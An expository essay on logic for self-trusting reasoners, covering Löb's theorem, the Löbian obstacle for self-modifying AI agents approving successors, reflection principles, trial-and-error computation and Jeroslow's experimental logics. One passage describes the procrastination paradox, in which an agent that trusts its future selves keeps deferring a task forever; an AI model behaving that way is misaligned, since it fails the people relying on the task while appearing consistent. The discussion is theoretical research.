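# Self-trust by trial and error: limit-computable approximations of true arithmetic

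## The problem of self-trust and the appeal of true arithmetic

Since 1931, the best-known result about what a system of reasoning can prove about itself has been negative. If a theory of arithmetic is consistent and strong enough for ordinary number theory, and a computer could list its theorems, then it does not prove its own consistency. This matters for any reasoner that acts on proofs and must decide whether to rely on conclusions that it, or a new reasoner it builds, will reach later. It needs some reason to expect that what is proved later will be true, and this is the problem of self-trust. True arithmetic, the set of all true sentences about the natural numbers, is attractive as an ideal because the theorem does not apply to it, but no program can list it.

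### Theories and the sentences they prove

These sentences belong to the first-order language of arithmetic, which has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and equality, the usual connectives ("not", "and", "if ... then"), and two quantifiers, "for every number" and "there is a number". Despite having so few symbols, the language can express claims about programs, formulas and proofs, because these are finite strings, which logicians code as numbers. After coding, "this program halts" and "that formula has a proof" are sentences about numbers.

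A theory is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them by logic. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *complete* if, for every sentence, it proves the sentence or its negation. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. It is *computably listed* if some program prints all its theorems and nothing else. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which consists of the basic rules for addition and multiplication, plus induction for every property that the language can express. PA is computably listed, and nearly all mathematicians believe it is sound, as we will assume from here on.

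Logicians sort sentences by the quantifiers at the front. The quantifiers are followed by a checkable test, meaning one that a program can carry out on any given numbers in finite time.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | some number passes the test | The program halts. |
| Π1 | every number passes the test | The program never halts. |
| Σ2 | for some x, every y passes the test | From some step on, the program prints nothing more. |
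| Π2 | for every x, some y passes the test | The program answers every request, sooner or later. |

The list goes on to Σ3, Π3 and beyond, with one more alternation of quantifiers at each level. Negating a Σ sentence gives a Π sentence of the same level.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence because, if a program halts, a finite calculation confirms it, and PA can reproduce that calculation. Nothing comparable holds for Π1 sentences, since watching a program run for a million years does not establish that it will run for ever.

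A consistent theory containing PA never proves a false Π1 sentence. If it proved that a program never halts when the program does halt, it would contradict itself, because PA proves that the program halts. But such a theory can prove a false Σ1 sentence, for example that a program halts when it actually runs forever, and no finite amount of calculation will expose the mistake.

We therefore need grades of soundness between consistency and full soundness. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories*, call a theory Σn-sound if it proves no false Σn sentence. They note that this is equivalent to the theory being consistent with the set of all true Πn sentences.

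### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent, computably listed theory that contains PA. Proofs in T are finite and a program can check them, so "T proves φ" can be written as a Σ1 sentence of arithmetic, □φ. The consistency of T is then the sentence "not □(0 = 1)", or Con(T) for short. This sentence is Π1 because it is true exactly when a search through all the proofs in T never finds a proof of 0 = 1.

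Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that T does not prove Con(T), so adding the negation of Con(T) to T as an axiom gives a consistent theory. This enlarged theory is not even Σ1-sound, because it falsely proves that the search for a contradiction in T succeeds.

The usual proof rests on three facts about □, the derivability conditions, which Chao and Seraji set out as follows:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
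- D2: T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- D3: T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

In 1955, Martin Löb used the same three facts to derive a stronger result, Löb's theorem: if T proves "if □φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if □φ, then φ" only when it proves φ itself. This seems odd at first, because anyone working in T would presumably grant at least that what T proves is true, and one would expect T to prove the implication for every φ, including those it cannot settle. The argument is short. By the diagonal lemma, a standard construction, there is a sentence λ that T proves equivalent to "if □λ, then φ". Now suppose that T proves "if □φ, then φ".

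1. T proves that λ implies "if □λ, then φ". By D1 and D2, T also proves that □λ implies "if □□λ, then □φ".
2. By D3, T proves that □λ implies □□λ. Together with step 1, □λ implies □φ.
3. By the supposition □φ implies φ, so T proves "if □λ, then φ".
4. But that is λ, up to provable equivalence. So T proves λ, and by D1 it proves □λ.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves φ.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1. "If □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is another way of writing Con(T), and if T proved it, T would prove 0 = 1.

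### A parent and its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, introduced the problem to the study of artificial agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released it as a draft. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), the paper models self-modification using agents whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents. The pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

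Suppose a parent agent controls the valve of a water tank. It may choose a setting s only after finding a proof in T of Safe(s), the sentence that the tank never overflows with this setting. The parent now considers building a successor to take over the valve, with the same rule and theory T, because the successor will be faster and will consider settings that the parent has never examined.

The parent must prove that the successor is safe too. By reading the successor's code, the parent can easily prove that the successor chooses a setting s only if T proves Safe(s). To conclude that the tank will be safe, the parent also needs the principle that if T proves Safe(s), then Safe(s).

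By Löb's theorem, T proves "if □Safe(s), then Safe(s)" only for settings s that it also proves safe. The argument above turns any proof of this implication into a proof of Safe(s), so the parent might as well examine the setting directly. If T proved the implication for all settings at once, it would prove every setting safe, including those that flood the building.

An agent can partly avoid this problem by building a weaker successor. A parent that reasons in PA plus the axiom Con(PA) can approve a successor that reasons in PA alone, at least where safety is a Π1 statement, as it is with the tank. But this successor cannot use the same argument to approve a copy of itself. It would have to choose a still weaker successor, so a line of agents that was supposed to improve would lose a little mathematical strength with each generation.

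In more detailed models the obstacle sits in the same place. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, studies agents with two components. A suggester looks for pairs of an action and a proof, and a verifier executes the action only if the proof is valid and establishes that the action has more expected utility than a fixed fallback policy. For such a parent to approve a successor of the same design, Soares requires that four things be provable in the parent's theory T:

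- that the successor really has this design, with proofs in some theory T′;
- that its fallback policy is at least as good as the parent's;
- that the parent's action really does install the successor;
- that for every formula φ(n) and every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

It is not enough for these conditions to be true. Soares later relaxes the condition on installation, so that the parent may allow for cosmic rays or interference by other agents, but he does not change the condition on T′. That condition excludes T′ = T, since one of its instances would then be Con(T). The theorem is a result about tiling, but it does not give the parent a way to trust its own theory.

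A parent needs a general proof because it can't check everything its successor will do. If it could predict each of the successor's actions, it would have no use for the successor. The alternative to such prediction is called *Vingean reflection*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of such problems, describes as trusting a future self to apply its intelligence to one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Similarly, a driver plans the route through an unfamiliar city before setting out and leaves the individual steps for later. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on the subject, explains that artificial agents able to improve themselves may come to far surpass human intelligence, so it matters a good deal how the first of them reasons about its later versions.

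*Embedded Agency* describes a second danger, the procrastination paradox, which arises when agents trust their future selves without justification. Such agents tend to be consistent but unsound, and they can put a task off forever because they can always do it later. Suppose the task is to press a button on some day. Each day the agent concludes that tomorrow's version will make sure it gets pressed, and does nothing. The Σ1 sentence "The button gets pressed on some day" is then false, but no single day refutes it, so an agent can believe it and still be consistent.

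Researchers have also tried changing the kind of agent. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write in *Understanding Trust* that tiling for agents that must prove things "faced serious obstacles due to Löb's Theorem", and they turn instead to agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though Armstrong gave no positive tiling result on that basis.

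### Reflection principles

Logicians call the sentences that the parent needed *reflection*. *Local reflection* for T is the collection of all sentences "if T proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. *Reflection for a class Γ* is the part of this collection with φ in Γ. Soares's condition on T′ is a stronger version, because it puts "for every number n" inside each sentence instead of using a separate sentence for each n.

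How much reflection an agent needs depends on what it means by "safe". Reflection for Π1 sentences is equivalent to consistency, because a consistent T proves no false Π1 sentence, and PA can carry out that argument. So the parent with the water tank was missing only one sentence, Con(T). An agent that wants to rely on its successor's promise to press a button needs reflection for Σ1 sentences. This is strictly stronger than consistency, since T plus the negation of Con(T) is consistent but proves a false Σ1 sentence. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent, computably listed T cannot prove even its own Π1 reflection, so it cannot prove any stronger form either.

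A person who believes in T can add its reflection principle as new axioms. The resulting theory is stronger, still computably listed, and sound if T is. It therefore cannot prove its own consistency. The person can repeat the step any number of times, but each new theory has the same limitation.

### Why true arithmetic escapes

True arithmetic, the set of all first-order sentences that are true of the natural numbers, is stronger than every theory in the ladder. It is complete because every sentence is either true or false. It is sound by definition, and therefore consistent. It also contains every instance of "if PA proves φ, then φ", because PA proves only truths.

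The same holds for any other sound theory. But if a computably listed theory T proves some false φ, then "if T proves φ, then φ" is false, and true arithmetic contains its negation. So true arithmetic includes the complete reflection principle for exactly the sound theories. A parent that could consult true arithmetic could perfectly test any proof-searching successor, whatever theory it used, and would never have to settle for a weaker theory.

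Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to theories that a program can list, and no program can list true arithmetic. If one could, we could find out whether any other program halts by waiting for the list to include either "it halts" or "it never halts", since one of the two would have to appear. This would solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

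The first drawback of true arithmetic is that no agent can run it, because the property that exempts it from Gödel's theorem also makes it uncomputable.

The second, less obvious drawback is that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, as Alfred Tarski proved in 1933. Suppose a formula True(x) were satisfied by the codes of exactly the true sentences. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ equivalent to "not True(λ)". If λ is true, then it does not satisfy the formula, so it is not true. If λ is false, then it satisfies the formula, so it is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

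This undercuts the idea of true arithmetic as a model of self-trust. As Chao and Seraji point out, writing Con(T) requires a formula that defines T, and no such formula exists for true arithmetic. "Everything in true arithmetic is true" is trivial in English, but it cannot be translated into the language of arithmetic. True arithmetic contains reflection for PA and for every other sound, computably listed theory, but it contains neither reflection for itself nor the negation, because its language has no sentence that expresses either. Adding a new symbol for truth does not help much, because the symbol covers only the old language and Tarski's argument applies again to the enlarged one.

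For each fixed n, a formula of arithmetic picks out the true Πn sentences. Chao and Seraji use this partial definition of truth to write "T is Σn-sound" as a single sentence of arithmetic. But the obvious large definable parts of true arithmetic lack self-trust. For every n, PA together with all the true Πn sentences cannot prove its own consistency, by a version of Löb's theorem for the stronger notion of proof. For n ≥ 1, no program can list such a theory, so being uncomputable is not enough for a theory to prove its own consistency, though some other uncomputable theories can.

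An agent therefore cannot have true arithmetic as its theory, and even if it could, it would be unable to express its endorsement of that theory. It can instead give provisional answers to arithmetical questions, keep calculating, and withdraw an answer when the calculation goes against it. It hopes to revise each answer only finitely often and to end on the truth, though it can never announce that it has done so. How much of true arithmetic can an agent reach by guessing in this way, and what kind of trust could it place in its own later answers, or in those of a successor, when any of them might still change?

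## What guessing with revision can and cannot decide

A program that may revise its answers can settle some questions that no ordinary program can, including whether another program halts. Between 1959 and 1965, logicians worked out exactly which questions these are. Guessing with revision cannot decide all of true arithmetic, because it works for sentences with one quantifier but already fails for sentences with two.

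### Trial and error

An ordinary decision procedure takes a question, computes an answer of "yes" or "no", and stops. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) required only that the procedure's last answer be correct. The procedure may change its answer any finite number of times, and there need not be any way to tell when it has made its last change.

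It is convenient to let the procedure run for ever and repeat its current answer whenever it has nothing new. A property P of numbers is then a *trial-and-error predicate* if there is a computable function f(x, s), with values "yes" and "no", such that for every x:

- if P(x) is true, then from some stage s on, f(x, s) is always yes;
- if P(x) is false, then from some stage s on, f(x, s) is always no.

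We call f a *guesser* and f(x, s) its guess about x at stage s. Sentences have numerical codes, so x may be the code of a sentence and P(x) may be the claim that this sentence is true.

Gold's *Limiting recursion* (1965) gave essentially the same definition in the same journal issue. In Gold's definition, an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if it generates an endless sequence of guesses that from some point on are all correct and identical. Problems that can be solved this way are now usually called *limit-computable*.

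Putnam called such questions decidable by "empirical" means. Someone who always bets on the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and ends up right, without ever being sure of it. *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (Schubert, 1974) reports a similar idea from Gold, that a thinker who acts on the current guess will eventually be acting on correct information.

### The halting problem, stage by stage

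Program A searches for a number n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime, and program B searches for an n for which it is even. Each program tests n = 0 at stage 0, n = 1 at stage 1, and so on, and halts if it finds such a number. For each program, the guesser starts with "never halts" and switches to "halts" if the program halts.

| Stage | Guess about A | Guess about B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never halts (wrong) | never halts (right) |
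| 39 | never halts (wrong) | never halts (right) |
| 40 | halts (right) | never halts (right) |
| 1,000,000 | halts (right) | never halts (right) |

Program A computes forty primes, from 41 to 1601, before n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Program B never halts, because n² + n is the product of two consecutive numbers and therefore even, so adding 41 always gives an odd number. The guesser does not use this argument, and is right about B only because its first guess was correct and no later step changed it.

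Up to stage 39 the two columns contain the same guesses. *Discrete Transfinite Computation* (2014) attributes the step from computable to non-computable sets to not knowing whether the guess will change again. If a program could calculate, for each x, a stage by which the guess had settled, we could run the guesser to that stage and read off the answer. The halting problem would then be computable, which it is not.

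The same method applies to consistency. Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, describes a procedure that starts with the answer "consistent", lists a theory's theorems one by one, and changes its answer if it finds a contradiction. Applied to PA, the procedure is right about Con(PA) from stage 0, although PA cannot prove Con(PA). This is a modest success because the procedure starts with the same answer for every theory, including the inconsistent ones.

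### Exactly the Δ2 predicates

A guesser can decide a predicate if and only if the predicate is Δ2, meaning we can write it in both Σ2 and Π2 form. This is the *limit lemma*, which Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959. Putnam gives his own proof for trial-and-error predicates.

One direction is quick to prove. If f decides P, then P(x) is true exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is yes, which is a Σ2 condition. P(x) is also true exactly when every stage has a later stage at which the guess is yes, which is a Π2 condition. The two conditions agree only because the guesses settle. Guesses that alternated forever would satisfy the Π2 condition but not the Σ2 condition.

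For the other direction, suppose P has both forms. Negating the Π2 form gives a Σ2 form for "not P(x)", so P(x) and its negation are each equivalent to a statement that some number a, called a witness, passes a test for every b. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so only that one has witnesses, and the guesser has to find out which one it is.

1. It puts all the candidates in one queue: 0 as a witness for P(x), 0 as a witness against, 1 for, 1 against, and so on.
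2. At stage s it runs the tests with every b up to s, and strikes out any candidate that fails one.
3. It guesses yes if the first remaining candidate is a witness for P(x), and no if it is a witness against.

Let w be the first real witness in the queue. Only finitely many candidates stand ahead of w, and each of them fails some test sooner or later. Once they are all gone, w is at the front and stays there, so the guess is correct from then on. (Putnam's rule for choosing the candidate is a little different, but the idea is the same.)

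Putnam also notes that the trial-and-error predicates are exactly those that an ordinary program could decide if it had access to correct answers to the halting problem.

### Paying for answers in mind changes

Some questions need fewer revisions than others. Putnam calls P a *k-trial predicate* if some guesser decides whether P holds of x, changing its guess at most k times for each x. The number k must be the same for every x, and the first guess does not count as a change.

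With k = 0 we get the computable predicates. With k = 1 we also get "the program halts", where the guess starts at no, and "the program never halts", where it starts at yes. With k = 2 we can add "the program prints exactly one line". The guess starts at no, switches to yes when a line appears, and switches back to no if a second follows.

Putnam proved that P is a k-trial predicate for some k if and only if P is a truth-functional combination of Σ1 predicates (one built from them with "and", "or" and "not"). For instance, "exactly one line" combines "at least one line" with the negation of "at least two lines".

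Every such combination has a bound. If it has m components, all Σ1, the guesser treats each one as false until it finds a calculation that confirms it, and works out the truth value of the whole from these provisional values. Each component can switch only once, from false to true, so the guess about the whole changes at most m times.

For the converse, suppose that f decides P with at most k changes. Let Yᵢ(x) mean that f makes at least i changes on x and that the i-th change is to yes. Let Nᵢ(x) mean the same with a change to no, and let Y₀(x) mean that the first guess is yes. All of these are Σ1, since running f for long enough confirms them when they are true. Putnam (1961), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's*, the longer report that preceded the article, then writes P out explicitly:

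P(x) if and only if Yₖ(x), or (Yₖ₋₁(x) and not Nₖ(x)), or ..., or (Y₀(x) and not N₁(x)).

Each clause describes one way for f to end on yes, by reaching it after a certain number of changes and then staying there.

In general, a cleverer guesser would need just as many changes. One example is the question of whether the number of lines a program prints, counting no further than k, is odd. For k = 2 this is the "exactly one line" question. For any guesser, we can write a program that simulates the guesser's guesses about that very program and prints its next line only when the current guess is correct. Each of the first k lines makes the current guess wrong, so a guesser that gets the question right must change its guess at least k times.

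Logicians call this ladder of predicates the Ershov hierarchy. They usually fix the first guess at no, as *On New Notions of Algorithmic Dimension, Immunity, and Medvedev Degree* (2022) does, so the count differs slightly from Putnam's. "The program never halts" can then require two changes, an immediate switch to yes and a later switch back to no. Under either count, the hierarchy does not collapse, and *Approximating approximate reasoning* (2021) extends this result to fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership.

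The bound may also depend on the question. If each question includes the cap k along with the program, no fixed number of changes is enough for all questions, but we can still read an upper bound off each one before we start. *On New Notions of Algorithmic Dimension, Immunity, and Medvedev Degree* calls sets with such a computable bound ω-c.e. For some other limit-computable predicates, the guesser changes its answer finitely often on every question, but no program can compute a bound on the number of changes beforehand.

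A bound on the number of changes is useful because a guesser that has used them all can declare its answer final. Godziszewski argues that mathematical knowability should nevertheless cover the unbounded case. The argument is that mathematicians already accept searching for a proof, which can change its answer once, from no to yes, so they should also accept a change from yes to no, and eventually any method whose answers always settle. The last step is the hardest to accept, because with unbounded revision there may be questions on which neither answer can ever be declared final. A search for a proof can at least give a final yes, and a search for a contradiction a final no.

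### A sentence that defeats any given guesser

A guesser decides true arithmetic in the limit if, for every sentence φ, it settles on yes when φ is true and on no when φ is false. No guesser does this, because for every guesser f there is a Σ2 sentence δ meaning "f's guesses about this sentence are eventually always no".

The construction of δ is the usual diagonal one. Given a number x, substitute x for the variable in the formula with code x, and run f on the resulting sentence. Let θ(x) express that, from some stage on, every guess is no. Because f is computable, this property has the form "for some s, every t after s passes a checkable test", so θ(x) can be taken to be a Σ2 formula. Let n be the code of θ(x), and let δ be the sentence θ(n). Substituting n into the formula with code n gives δ, so δ is true exactly when, from some stage on, all of f's guesses about δ are no.

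There are three possibilities for f:

- **f settles on yes.** Then its guesses are not eventually always no, so δ is false and f has ended on the wrong answer.
- **f settles on no.** Then its guesses are eventually always no, so δ is true and f has again ended on the wrong answer.
- **f never settles.** Then yes keeps coming back, so δ is false, but f has no final answer to give.

δ has a definite truth value in each case, so it involves no paradox, unlike the liar sentence, but f either gets it wrong or never settles it. Following Robert Jeroslow, Godziszewski uses a sentence of the same kind against theories that revise their theorems.

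We could patch f by building in the right answer to δ, but the patched guesser is a different program and has its own diagonal sentence. The sentence δ is decidable by itself, since either the program that always answers yes or the one that always answers no is right about it. However, no single guesser is right about all Σ2 sentences.

So guessing with revision first fails at Σ2, far below the whole of arithmetic. It also fails for Π2 sentences, because swapping yes and no would turn a guesser for Π2 sentences into one for Σ2 sentences. This matters for judging successors because "the program eventually answers every request" is a Π2 sentence, and no guesser settles on the right answer for every possible program.

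A natural method of guessing whether Σ2 sentences are true can fail to settle on an answer. For the sentence "from some step on, the program prints nothing more", we could guess no at every step where the program prints a line and yes at every other step. If the program prints only finitely many lines, the guess settles on yes. But if it prints each prime number as it finds it, the guess changes to no at every new prime and back to yes between primes, forever.

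This attempt eventually accepts each true sentence of this kind for good, but it keeps accepting and withdrawing each false one forever. A set is *stably enumerable* if its members are exactly the items that some revising program at some point accepts and never afterwards withdraws. The stably enumerable sets are exactly the Σ2 sets, and the set of all true Σ2 sentences is one of them. A revising program can therefore stably accept exactly the true Σ2 sentences, but it cannot also stably reject all the false ones.

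There is no such gap for Σ1 and Π1 sentences, and one guesser can settle correctly on all of them by treating each sentence separately. It would miss some Π1 truths if its settled beliefs also had to be consistent, contain PA and include everything that follows from them.

### One limit inside another

A second limit lets us decide questions beyond Σ2. We replace the single guesser with an infinite sequence of guessers, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each guesser m eventually settles on a final answer, and these final answers also settle as m grows. The answer for x is then lim_{m→∞} lim_{n→∞} g(x, m, n), where g is computable and g(x, m, n) is the nth guess of guesser m.

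Suppose a program prints lines at steps 3, 10 and 500, and never again. Guesser m starts with yes and switches to no if a line appears after step m. Guessers 0 to 499 all end on no, while guesser 500 and all later ones stay at yes. As m increases, the final answers therefore settle on yes, which is correct because the printing eventually stops. For a program that prints the primes, every guesser ends on no, which is also correct because the printing never stops.

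Schubert pictured such a procedure as an ever-growing community of thinkers. His example was the search for the shortest program that reproduces an endless list of inputs and outputs. Each thinker tries to match a longer initial part of the list than the previous thinker did, and in the long run all but finitely many of them have found a correct program. However, there is no method, even in the limit, for telling which of them have.

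Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting recursion and the arithmetic hierarchy*, explain what an agent loses when a second limit is added. An agent with one limit can act on the latest value and be wrong only finitely often, but with two limits it cannot in general compute a single running guess that ends up correct, because such a guess would reduce two limits to one. The example of the printed lines shows why, since at any moment infinitely many guessers have not yet seen a line after their own step and still answer yes, whichever of the two programs is running.

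Criscuolo and colleagues also determined exactly how far nesting reaches. A procedure with k nested limits can decide the predicates that have both a Σ form and a Π form with k + 1 quantifier blocks, and no others. A block is a run of quantifiers of the same kind. Schubert had put these predicates only within 2k blocks, since each limit seems to contribute a "for some" and a "for every". But when a limit exists we can express it in either order, and a good choice of order lets neighbouring blocks merge. For two limits:

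- Outer limit as "for some, for every" and inner limit as "for every, for some": the two middle quantifiers merge, which leaves a Σ3 form.
- Outer limit as "for every, for some" and inner limit as "for some, for every": the middle quantifiers merge again, which leaves a Π3 form.

It follows that n nested limits are enough to decide the truth of all Σn and Πn sentences, which have n alternating blocks of quantifiers, and that n − 1 limits are not enough.

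No fixed number of limits decides all of true arithmetic. Suppose that k limits did, using some computable function g. Then "the k-fold limit of g at x is yes" would be a formula of arithmetic satisfied by exactly the codes of the true sentences, and Tarski's theorem rules out such a formula. We can decide any given sentence by using as many limits as it has quantifier blocks, but that number has no upper bound across all sentences.

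### Idealising an agent at the level of one limit

Anyone who studies ideal reasoners has to decide how uncomputable the ideal may be. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) distinguish several levels of computability for functions with numerical values, such as probabilities, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. A program may calculate the value exactly, approximate it to any chosen precision, or approach it from below. The weakest level on their list, limit-computability, requires only that the approximations converge, with no indication of how close they are to the value.

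This last level is arguably the natural one for an ideal agent, even if convergence is extremely slow. A less uncomputable ideal would give up a lot, including correct final answers about which programs halt, while a more uncomputable one would be hard to connect with anything real. If an ideal is a single limit, a real program can run for a while and produce a provisional version of it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, compare this to an *anytime algorithm*, which we can stop at any point and still get a preliminary answer. An ideal that requires two limits has no such sequence of provisional versions.

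One could also give up on a single best agent. There might be a series of limit-computable agents, each stronger than those before it, with no limit-computable agent stronger than all of them. A designer would then have to choose an agent far enough along the series and approximate it.

The level matters because an approach that looks promising at one level may be impossible at another. It was unclear whether this was the case for reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this randomised program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. Such oracles let ideal agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. A program might query the oracle to find out which of its own outputs is more likely and then produce the other one, but the oracle can handle this by answering at random. Both outputs then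 have probability exactly 1/2, and at the exact threshold any answer is acceptable.

The original existence proof used the axiom of choice and gave no way to approximate a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues showed that a limit-computable one exists. Their program lists all possible questions and builds tables of provisional answers. A table at level k assigns each of the first k questions a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The program can check in finite time whether a table conflicts with itself by running the relevant programs for k steps. It extends a table if it can and otherwise backtracks. Each level has only finitely many tables, and some chain of extensions goes on forever, so the search settles on such a chain and its answers converge.

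A reflective oracle of this kind cannot solve the halting problem, because its random answers give too little information. Wyeth and colleagues build on the result to obtain limit-computable strategies for agents that learn about each other while playing an unknown game. The guesser in the diagonal argument cannot avoid contradiction by answering at random, because it must settle on yes or no.

Approximability is still a weak requirement. A limit-computable ideal may be impractical, since there may be no computable bound on how long the guesses take to converge. The requirement is more useful for ruling ideals out. If no computable sequence of guesses converges to an ideal, it is hard to see how more computing time would bring a real agent closer to it. The requirements for an agent with one limit and a free first guess are as follows.

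| Questions | Mind changes needed | Which verdict is final when it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable without quantifiers | None | Both |
| Σ1 sentences | At most one, from no to yes | Yes |
| Π1 sentences | At most one, from yes to no | No |
| Combinations of m Σ1 sentences | At most m | Whichever verdict follows the m-th change |
| Δ2 predicates in general | Finitely many on each question, perhaps with no computable bound | Neither, in general |
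| Σ2 sentences | No guesser settles correctly on all; one can settle on yes for exactly the true ones | Neither, in general |
| Π2 sentences | No guesser settles correctly on all; one can settle on no for exactly the false ones | Neither, in general |
| All sentences of arithmetic | No guesser settles correctly on all, and no fixed number of nested limits is enough | Neither, in general |

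## Why settled and consistent beliefs must miss simple truths

The guesser that is right about every Π1 sentence judges each sentence separately, but a reasoner also draws conclusions from its beliefs. Suppose a reasoner accepts PA, believes everything that follows from its beliefs, never ends up with a contradiction, and still settles on a verdict for every sentence. It must then fail to believe at least one true Π1 sentence. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts does not avoid this problem.

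The difficulty arises when a conclusion could follow from any of infinitely many premises. For example, "From some step on, the program prints nothing more" follows from "it prints nothing after step 0", or from "it prints nothing after step 1", and so on. Each premise is a Π1 sentence, so the guesser can settle it. But to settle whether the conclusion follows from its beliefs, the guesser would have to find out whether at least one premise is never refuted, and no guesser can do that for every program.

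### Theories that change over time

Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, introduced a general model of a theory that proceeds by trial and error. An *experimental logic* is a computable relation H(t, x, y), which we read as "at time t, the logic accepts y as a justification of the sentence x". The justification y is some finite object, such as a proof from the axioms in force at time t, and the axioms may come and go. Godziszewski sets out three definitions:

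- A sentence is *recurring* if, at infinitely many times, the logic accepts some justification of it.
- A sentence is *stable* if there is a single justification that the logic accepts at every time from some point on.
- The logic is *convergent* if all its recurring sentences are stable.

A sentence can be recurring without being stable even if the logic always has a justification for it. For example, a mathematician might have a proof of some conjecture every week, but each week find a mistake in last week's proof and replace it with a new one.

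*Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (Hájek 1977) uses a simpler relation H(t, φ), "the logic accepts φ at time t", and calls φ stable if this holds at all but finitely many times. We can translate the older definition into this one by having the logic briefly withdraw a sentence whenever its leading justification fails. Under both definitions, the stable sentences of a logic can form any Σ2 set, the recurring sentences any Π2 set, and the theorems of a convergent logic any Δ2 set. A convergent logic is therefore a guesser, and its theorems are the sentences for which its final answer is yes.

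### The truth that a settled theory omits

Jeroslow's theorem states that if the set of theorems T of a convergent experimental logic is consistent, contains PA, and is closed under logical deduction, then some true Π1 sentence is not in T.

Let f be a guesser for which sentences are in T, and let δ be the diagonal sentence "f's guesses about this sentence are eventually always no". The guesses are now only about whether δ is in T, rather than whether it is true as before, and because T is limit-computable, they settle on the right answer. Let s be a stage from which f's guess about δ never changes.

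Suppose that f settles on no, so that δ is not in T.

1. The sentence "every guess about δ from stage s on is no" is true, and it is Π1. Call it σ.
2. PA proves that σ implies δ, because δ only claims that there is some such stage.
3. If σ were in T, then δ would be too. So σ is not in T.

Now suppose that f settles on yes, so that δ is in T.

1. This time let σ be "every guess about δ from stage s on is yes", which is again a true Π1 sentence.
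2. PA proves that σ implies "not δ".
3. If σ were in T, then T would contain both δ and its negation. T is consistent, so σ is not in T.

In both cases the missing truth is that the guess about δ has settled. The same argument works for every stage after s, so waiting longer does not help. (Godziszewski's proof takes a different route, through a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not recurring".)

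A theory can omit a truth without asserting anything false. PA omits Con(PA) in this way, and it is a convergent logic because a search for proofs changes its answer at most once per sentence. We can add all the true Π1 sentences to PA without contradiction, but by Jeroslow's theorem the resulting theory is no longer limit-computable.

The theorem also leaves open which truth is missing. That truth need not be the theory's own consistency, since Jeroslow found a convergent theory that proves itself consistent.

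### Complete theories assert something false

If T is complete and does not contain σ, it contains "not σ", which is a false Σ1 sentence. So every complete, consistent, limit-computable extension of PA proves that some program halts when it never does. One such program runs f on δ from stage s on and halts if the guess ever changes.

For each particular stage t from s on, PA can prove what the guess at t is, so T contains the true statement "the guess at stage t is the same as at stage s". Yet T also contains the statement that the guess changes at some stage after s. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. The procrastinating agent's belief about the button has the same form.

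Salehi and Seraji (2015), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, cite the result that true arithmetic is the only ω-consistent complete extension of PA.

Complete theories of this kind exist. The standard construction goes through a list of all sentences, adding each one if it is consistent with what is already there and adding its negation otherwise. A guesser can carry this out in the limit. At stage s, it considers every way of answering yes or no to the first s sentences, in dictionary order with yes before no, and adopts the first combination in which s steps of searching have not found a contradiction with PA. A combination that has failed never comes back, so the answers to the first n sentences, taken together, can only move forward in this order. They change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is seven times for the first three sentences. So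 even a computable bound on the number of mind changes does not prevent a complete theory from asserting falsehoods.

The order of the list determines which falsehoods the guesser asserts. If "PA is inconsistent" comes first, the guesser accepts it at once and never withdraws it, because PA does not refute it. Putting Con(PA) first prevents this error, and we can also put any finite number of other true Π1 sentences at the head of the list, but Jeroslow's theorem guarantees that an error remains further down.

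### What if the beliefs need not settle?

The obvious way to avoid the theorem is to give up convergence. At stage s, a program can accept every proof of length up to s whose premises are axioms of PA or Π1 sentences with no counterexample found so far. The program never withdraws a proof whose premises are all true. If a premise is false, the program eventually finds a counterexample and withdraws the proof. The stable sentences are therefore exactly the theorems of the theory whose axioms are those of PA and all true Π1 sentences, and this theory is sound.

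The theory proves every true Σ2 sentence as well as every true Π1 sentence. If a Σ2 sentence is true, some number x is a witness, and the claim that x is a witness is a true Π1 sentence. But as Salehi and Seraji report, Hájek showed that the theory leaves some Π2 sentence undecided. Some sentences must also recur without ever becoming stable, since otherwise the logic would be convergent.

The theory is just as hard to compute if we add only the Π1 sentences that PA cannot decide, because Godziszewski shows that this gives exactly the same theory. These sentences are all true, since PA refutes every false Π1 sentence. The only true Π1 sentences left out are the ones PA already proves.

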